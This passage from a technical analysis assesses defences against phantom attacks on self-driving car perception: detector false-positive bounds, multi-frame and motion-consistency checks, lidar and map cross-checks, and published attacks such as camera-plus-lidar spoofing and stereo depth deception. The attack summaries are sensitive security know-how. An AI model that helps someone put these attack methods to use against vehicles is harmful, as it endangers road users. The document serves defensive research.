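GhostBusters flagged no real signs in its test, but a car passes far more signs in its lifetime than the test contained. If n is the number of independent real signs passed without a false alarm, the formula used earlier for untested devices gives a 95% upper bound on the FPR of

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The test set had 5,108 images, and it is unclear how many showed real signs. If half did, n is 2,554 and the bound is 0.12%, or about 1.2 false alarms per 1,000 signs. The bound would be 0.07% if 80% of the images showed real signs, and 0.29% if 20% did.

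The bound applies even though the group chose the threshold on these same images. If the threshold equals the highest score among n real signs, the chance that more than a share p of new signs score above it is (1 − p)^n, which gives the same formula.

The bigger problem is that several frames of one sign are not independent. If each sign appears in m frames and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then n images are worth about

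n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. A sign filmed in 100 frames would contribute about 20 to the test set under a random 80/20 split. With m = 20, the bound changes as follows:

| Correlation between frames | Equivalent number of signs | Upper bound on FPR |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2,554 | 0.12% |
| 0.5 | 243 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 128 | 2.3% |

The near-copies in the training set weaken the evidence further.

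### The share of alarms that are true

Phantoms are presumably very rare in traffic. If one in a million detected signs were a phantom, which is a guess, then at a false positive rate of 0.12% the detector would flag that phantom and almost 1,200 real signs. Under 0.1% of its alarms would be true.

The same calculation in terms of odds is

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × TPR/FPR

With GhostBusters' TPR of 99.4%, the ratio TPR/FPR is about 850. An alarm therefore raises the probability of a phantom about 850-fold, but only from 0.0001% to 0.085%. For half the alarms to be true, the FPR would have to be about one in a million. Showing that the FPR is this low with 95% confidence would require testing three million different real signs without a false alarm.

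How often the alarm is right depends heavily on where the car is. Near a hacked billboard, perhaps one sign in 100 is a phantom, and the same alarm would then be right about 90% of the time. A single car has no information about whether a nearby billboard is hacked, but a manufacturer that collects alarms from many cars might notice that the alarms come from one place.

### The costs of the two errors

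Let p be the probability that an object is a phantom, C_ignore the cost of ignoring a real object, and C_obey the cost of reacting to a phantom. Ignoring the object is the better choice only if

p > C_ignore/(C_ignore + C_obey)

The cost ratios below are invented:

| Object | C_ignore : C_obey | Ignore only if p exceeds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pedestrian | 1,000 : 1 | 99.9% |
| Stop sign | 20 : 1 | 95% |
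| Sign that raises the speed limit | 1 : 20 | 5% |

Ignoring a real pedestrian could kill someone, while braking for a phantom usually causes only a jolt. A driver who misses a real speed limit increase loses a little time, but obeying a phantom 90 km/h sign on a 30 km/h street could be dangerous.

In ordinary traffic, an alarm that raises p to 0.085% does not justify ignoring any of these objects. It can still justify a cheaper response, such as looking for longer. The time the car can spend looking before it has to brake hard is

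t = Z/v − v/(2a)

where Z is the distance to the object, v the car's speed and a its braking deceleration. At 54 km/h (15 m/s) and 7 m/s², a car has 1.6 seconds to spare for a pedestrian 40 m ahead but only 0.26 seconds at 20 m. At 30 frames per second, that is 47 frames or seven, before allowing for any delay in the brakes.

The response should therefore depend on both the object and the time available:

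- **Pedestrian close ahead:** brake, whatever the phantom detector's verdict.
- **Pedestrian further away:** ease off the accelerator and check more frames and other sensors.
- **Stop sign:** slow down gently and alert the driver.
- **Higher speed limit:** keep to the old limit until the checks agree.

Traffic behind the car also matters. Sudden braking does little harm on an empty road, but it could cause a collision on a motorway if a lorry is close behind.

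### Combining several frames

A detector can reduce both kinds of error by requiring alarms in several frames, for example at least three of five. If each frame has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, and errors are independent between frames, this rule raises the TPR to 99.1% and lowers the FPR to 0.001%.

The false alarms that remain will mostly come from signs that look odd in every frame. If 0.2% of real signs have dirt or damage that always triggers an alarm, the FPR cannot fall below 0.2%, however many frames are used. That is 200 times the rate in the independent case.

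Split-second phantoms also limit the method because they appear in few frames. The 100 ms projection that fooled the Mobileye fills only three frames at 30 frames per second. All three would have to trigger an alarm, which lowers the TPR from 99.1% to 73%. The 500 ms stop sign in the Tesla test fills 15 frames, so five would be available.

The software could also wait to react until an object has been visible for half a second. This would filter out many split-second phantoms, but a car at 54 km/h travels 7.5 m in that time. The delay may be acceptable for a speed-limit sign 60 m away, but not for a pedestrian at 20 m.

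An object's sudden appearance is itself suspicious. *PerceMon* (2021), a tool for monitoring vision software, includes a rule that a confidently detected object away from the picture's edges must also have been there in the previous frame. A stop sign that flashes up in an advertisement breaks this rule immediately, but so does a child who steps out from behind a parked van. Object detectors also often miss a real object for a frame and find it again in the next, which breaks the rule too.

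*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes a similar monitor that reports objects that keep appearing and disappearing. The survey also describes a monitor that learns the usual size of objects in each part of the image, so it could detect a phantom of the wrong size without being trained on examples of phantoms.

### Sign memory in commercial cars

Commercial systems commonly store the signs they detect, so a single false detection can persist. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds, according to *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, but these systems can keep a stored sign with no time limit.

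Suppose an attack succeeds with probability q at each of n independent moments when the system could detect the sign. The chances of success for the whole approach are then

hiding a real sign: qⁿ

creating a false sign: 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 50% and n = 10, hiding succeeds in 0.1% of approaches and creating succeeds in 99.9%. The study found that the success rates of some published hiding attacks fell from roughly 50% to 90% by older measures to 6.6% or less when it accounted for memory.

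Its road tests covered 30 combinations of car, sign and attack method across four car models. The attack had no effect in 28 of them. But every attack used printed patches to hide real signs, so the low success rate is not evidence that phantoms would fail.

Memory also makes a phantom detector's misses more serious. If the detector misses 5% of phantoms at each of ten independent moments, a phantom enters the memory in 40% of approaches. Storing a sign only after it passes the detector three times in a row would reduce this to about 0.1%. The improvement would be much smaller if the misses came from one smooth wall that made the detector fail in every frame.

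The software could also delete a sign that vanishes before the car reaches it. This would remove a split-second phantom from memory, but also a real sign hidden by a lorry or an attack. Deletion therefore makes more sense for a sign that raises the speed limit than for a stop sign.

### Checking whether objects move as expected

Some checks need no examples of phantoms because they learn or calculate how real objects should move. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues) presents PercepGuard, which checks whether an object's motion fits its label.

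The object detector and tracker supply a label and a box around the object in each frame. PercepGuard passes the position, height and width of successive boxes to a recurrent neural network, which processes them in sequence. The network uses only these numbers to classify the object, for example as a car or a person. If this class differs from the object detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm. It needs about five frames, or 0.17 seconds.

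For a physical test, the researchers mounted a 40-inch monitor on the back of a vehicle and drove behind it. In other runs, they projected the pictures onto the vehicle instead. The first set used ordinary pictures of people and stop signs, much like a phantom attack:

| Picture | Device | Recognised by the object detector | Flagged by PercepGuard |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| People | Monitor | 63.2% | 83.3% |
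| People | Projector | 58.8% | 100% |
| Stop signs | Monitor | 40.0% | 100% |
| Stop signs | Projector | 20.0% | 100% |

The second set used patterns designed to make the object detector label a truck as a person, and PercepGuard caught all of these. It detected 43 of the 45 attacks in total. The two it missed were pictures of people while both vehicles were moving at only 2 mph, a plausible speed for a pedestrian. The 45 attacks covered eight combinations of picture and device, an average of fewer than six attacks per combination. Even six detections out of six would be compatible with a true TPR of 61%.

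These results probably do not extend to roadside phantoms. A stop sign on a moving truck is easy to detect because real stop signs don't move. A sign projected onto a wall stays still and grows in the image as the car approaches, just like a real sign. A standing phantom pedestrian may also produce plausible bounding boxes.

PercepGuard's false positive rate was 5% on real driving videos and 8% in the CARLA simulator. If a car passed 1,000 objects in an hour, a 5% rate would mean 50 false alarms. Man and colleagues therefore recommend that PercepGuard send the planning software a warning, not an instruction to ignore the object.

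They also simulated attackers who knew about PercepGuard. Using boxes alone, PercepGuard caught 85.7% of the attacks that used the largest patches. Adding the car's speed and its speed relative to the object raised this to 99.4%. If the attacker also falsified the speed sensor and lidar readings, the TPR fell to 72.7%. A simulated projector powerful enough to alter more than half the picture reduced the TPR to 42% with boxes alone.

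Other groups had less success with it:

- *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) tested PercepGuard on 147 sequences in which an attack made cars look like pedestrians to the object detector. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.781. A TPR of 99% and an FPR of 5% would give about 0.97 with equal numbers of attacked and ordinary sequences.
- *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) used false lidar signals to shift the boxes around real objects slightly. PercepGuard detected the attack in only four of 400 scenes, because the shifted boxes still moved believably.

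### Comparing reported distance with the scene

PhyScout, presented by Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *PhyScout*, checks whether an object is at the distance the driving software reports. It works in four steps:

1. It finds distinctive points in the camera picture, such as corners and edges.
2. It matches them across frames and calculates their positions in three dimensions from the car's movement.
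3. For a detected obstacle, it assigns the reported distance to the points inside the box and calculates where they should appear in the picture.
4. It raises an alarm if they are too far from their actual positions.

The driving software might place a phantom pedestrian at 15 m because of its size when it is on a wall 40 m away. The points inside its box would then move like points on a wall at 40 m, which does not match the reported distance. A phantom sign on the same wall might pass this check, since the software could correctly place both the sign and the wall at 40 m.

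Xu and colleagues simulated a false obstacle by inserting a box into the messages of Baidu's Apollo software while the camera picture showed an empty road. They did not test a projected or displayed phantom. PhyScout detected the false obstacle in about 55 ms on an ordinary processor, without a graphics card. Apollo took 208 ms to change the car's controls in response to an obstacle, so the detection was fast enough to prevent this.

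The physical test of PhyScout used a small indoor vehicle and printed stop signs altered to escape detection. PhyScout caught every attack and raised no false alarms on ordinary signs. The paper mentions both 10 and 20 trials, each with three ordinary signs, so there were 30 or 60 chances for a false alarm. The true FPR could still be as high as 10% if there were 30 chances, or 5% if there were 60.

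PhyScout also withstood two attacks that altered the points in the picture. Both tried to increase the error that triggers the alarm, so the tests show that it is hard to cause false alarms. They don't show whether an attacker using a phantom could keep the error low enough to avoid detection.

### Comparison with phantom-specific detectors

Nobody appears to have tested PercepGuard or PhyScout on the same phantoms as GhostBusters or DeGhost. The results come from different attacks:

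| Detector | Camera attack tested | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GhostBusters | Projected road signs | 99.4% | None in the test |
| PercepGuard | Pictures and patterns on a moving vehicle | 43 of 45 | 5% on driving videos |
| PhyScout | Altered printed stop signs | All | None in 30 or 60 checks |

GhostBusters' lower false-alarm rate may be partly due to an easier test, since the real signs in it came from the same recordings as the training data. PercepGuard's 5% false-alarm rate is too high for automatic action, but it was tested against physical attacks using both a monitor and a projector, without training on either.

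*Fight Fire with Fire* compared both kinds of defence on one attack, though not on phantoms. Its own defence, designed against adversarial patches, had F1 scores of 0.812 to 0.834, compared with 0.781 for PercepGuard, so specialised training apparently gave only a small advantage there.

*Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* combines the two approaches in a detector that checks whether a lens-flare ghost overlaps a detected object, then uses consistency over space and time to remove false alarms. In the worst case, the detector's equal error rate was 5%, meaning it missed 5% of attacks at the threshold that gave a 5% false-alarm rate.

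### Lidar, radar and maps

Lidar can check directly whether something solid is where the camera detects an object. With a beam spacing of 0.2 degrees across and 0.4 degrees down, a pedestrian 15 m away returns about 150 laser points. If the object is a phantom on the road, the points come from the road surface instead. At 60 m, a real pedestrian returns only about ten points, so missing points are weaker evidence of a phantom.

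Lidar has more trouble with signs, because a wall or screen returns points at the same distance as the phantom on it. The brightness of the laser return may help, since most real signs have a reflective coating that sends back a strong signal and a painted wall does not. Electronic signs would need an exception, and this check still needs testing on phantoms.

Radar is less suitable for signs and standing pedestrians. Many stationary objects, including bridges and crash barriers, reflect radar, so driver-assistance software often gives these reflections little weight.

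Whether an extra sensor stops an attack depends on how the software resolves disagreements between sensors. Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey that a false detection matters only if it overrides the other sensors and affects the car's behaviour. A sudden stop also normally requires an obstacle close to the car, but software that predicts movement can predict a collision with a false vehicle further away, and the car may then brake for it.

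**Maps.** The car can also compare a sign with a map of known signs. Suppose 2% of real signs are missing from the map and a phantom is always missing. A missing entry then makes a phantom 50 times as likely. The next table combines this with the GhostBusters alarm and an invented third check that has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 4%:

| Evidence so far | Phantom becomes more likely by a factor of | Probability of a phantom |
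|---|---:|---:|
| No alarm yet | – | 0.0001% |
| GhostBusters alarm | 850 | 0.085% |
| Sign missing from the map | 50 | 4.1% |
| Alarm from the third check | 20 | 46% |

Three fairly good checks can therefore turn a one-in-a-million suspicion into an even chance if their errors are independent, but often they won't be. A temporary sign at roadworks may be dirty, in an unusual place and missing from the map, so it could trigger all three alarms. A map also doesn't help with pedestrians.

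### Spoofing the camera and lidar together

In April 2026, *Cross-Modal Phantom* described an attack in which an infrared projector creates a false object for the camera while a second device injects matching points into the lidar. The software then finds no disagreement between the two sensors.

The researchers simulated the result by adding pictures and lidar points of a false object to 400 recorded street scenes, at distances of 20 to 40 m. The object deceived the driving model in 342 scenes (85.5%). The rate was 88% for vehicles and 83% for pedestrians.

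These results are best read as a warning about software, because the projector and the lidar device were not built for the study. A real attacker would need to synchronise both signals to within tens of milliseconds and keep them aligned as the car moves. It is also unclear how much the camera picture contributed, because the model was based on PointPillars, a network originally designed for lidar alone, and the study gives no separate result for the injected lidar points.

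A phantom detector is worth keeping even in a car with lidar, because it could still examine the part of the attack that targets the camera. The study did not test this.

### False depth in stereo cameras

A stereo camera measures distance by finding the same point in two pictures taken side by side. The distance is

Z = f × B/d

where f is the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the two lenses, and d the shift between the pictures in pixels. With f = 1,000 and B = 12 cm, an object at 10 m shifts by 12 pixels.

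A repeating pattern makes the match ambiguous. If the stripes are four pixels apart, shifts of 8, 12 and 16 pixels fit almost equally well, but they correspond to distances of 15 m, 10 m and 7.5 m. The software may choose the wrong shift.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, exploited this weakness with simple repeating patterns. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer. In a driving test, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. They also demonstrated the attack at up to 40 km/h in the CARLA simulator.

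A repeated pattern alone doesn't always fool a stereo camera. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a plain repeated patch at 7 m gave a measured distance of 7.1 m, so the attack needed a more carefully designed pattern. Bhupathiraju and colleagues attribute their control over depth to the way stereo cameras sample and calibrate their images, which may explain why simpler patterns worked for them. *DoubleStar* (2021) used two bright lights that the software mistook for one nearby object.

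This matters for phantom detection because using two cameras is one proposed way to check a phantom's size and distance. An attacker could try adding a repeating pattern to a screen so that the phantom appears to stand in front of the screen. Nobody appears to have tested this combination. Lidar or the movement of the scene between frames might still expose the phantom, although Bhupathiraju and colleagues also deceived a model that combines stereo cameras with lidar. They found that existing defences failed against their attack, and they propose using the similarity scores from stereo matching to find and suppress false distances.

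### Deployment and standards

No car manufacturer or supplier appears to have announced that it uses a phantom detector. Manufacturers seldom publish such details, so some may have similar checks without saying so.

To get new vehicle types approved in countries that apply UN Regulation No. 155, manufacturers must manage cybersecurity risks. ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to analyse those risks during development. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but misjudges its surroundings, and it excludes cybersecurity threats.

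Braking for a person on an ordinary poster therefore falls under ISO 21448, while showing the same picture to trick the car is a security matter. None of the three requires a phantom detector or sets a minimum TPR for one.

A manufacturer could start by running the detector in customers' cars to record alarms without affecting the driving. Engineers could then check the saved pictures. If 10,000 cars each passed 300 signs, that would give three million observations, the number needed to test for an FPR of one in a million. But many of these would be of the same signs, so the manufacturer would have to count different signs and places as well as alarms.
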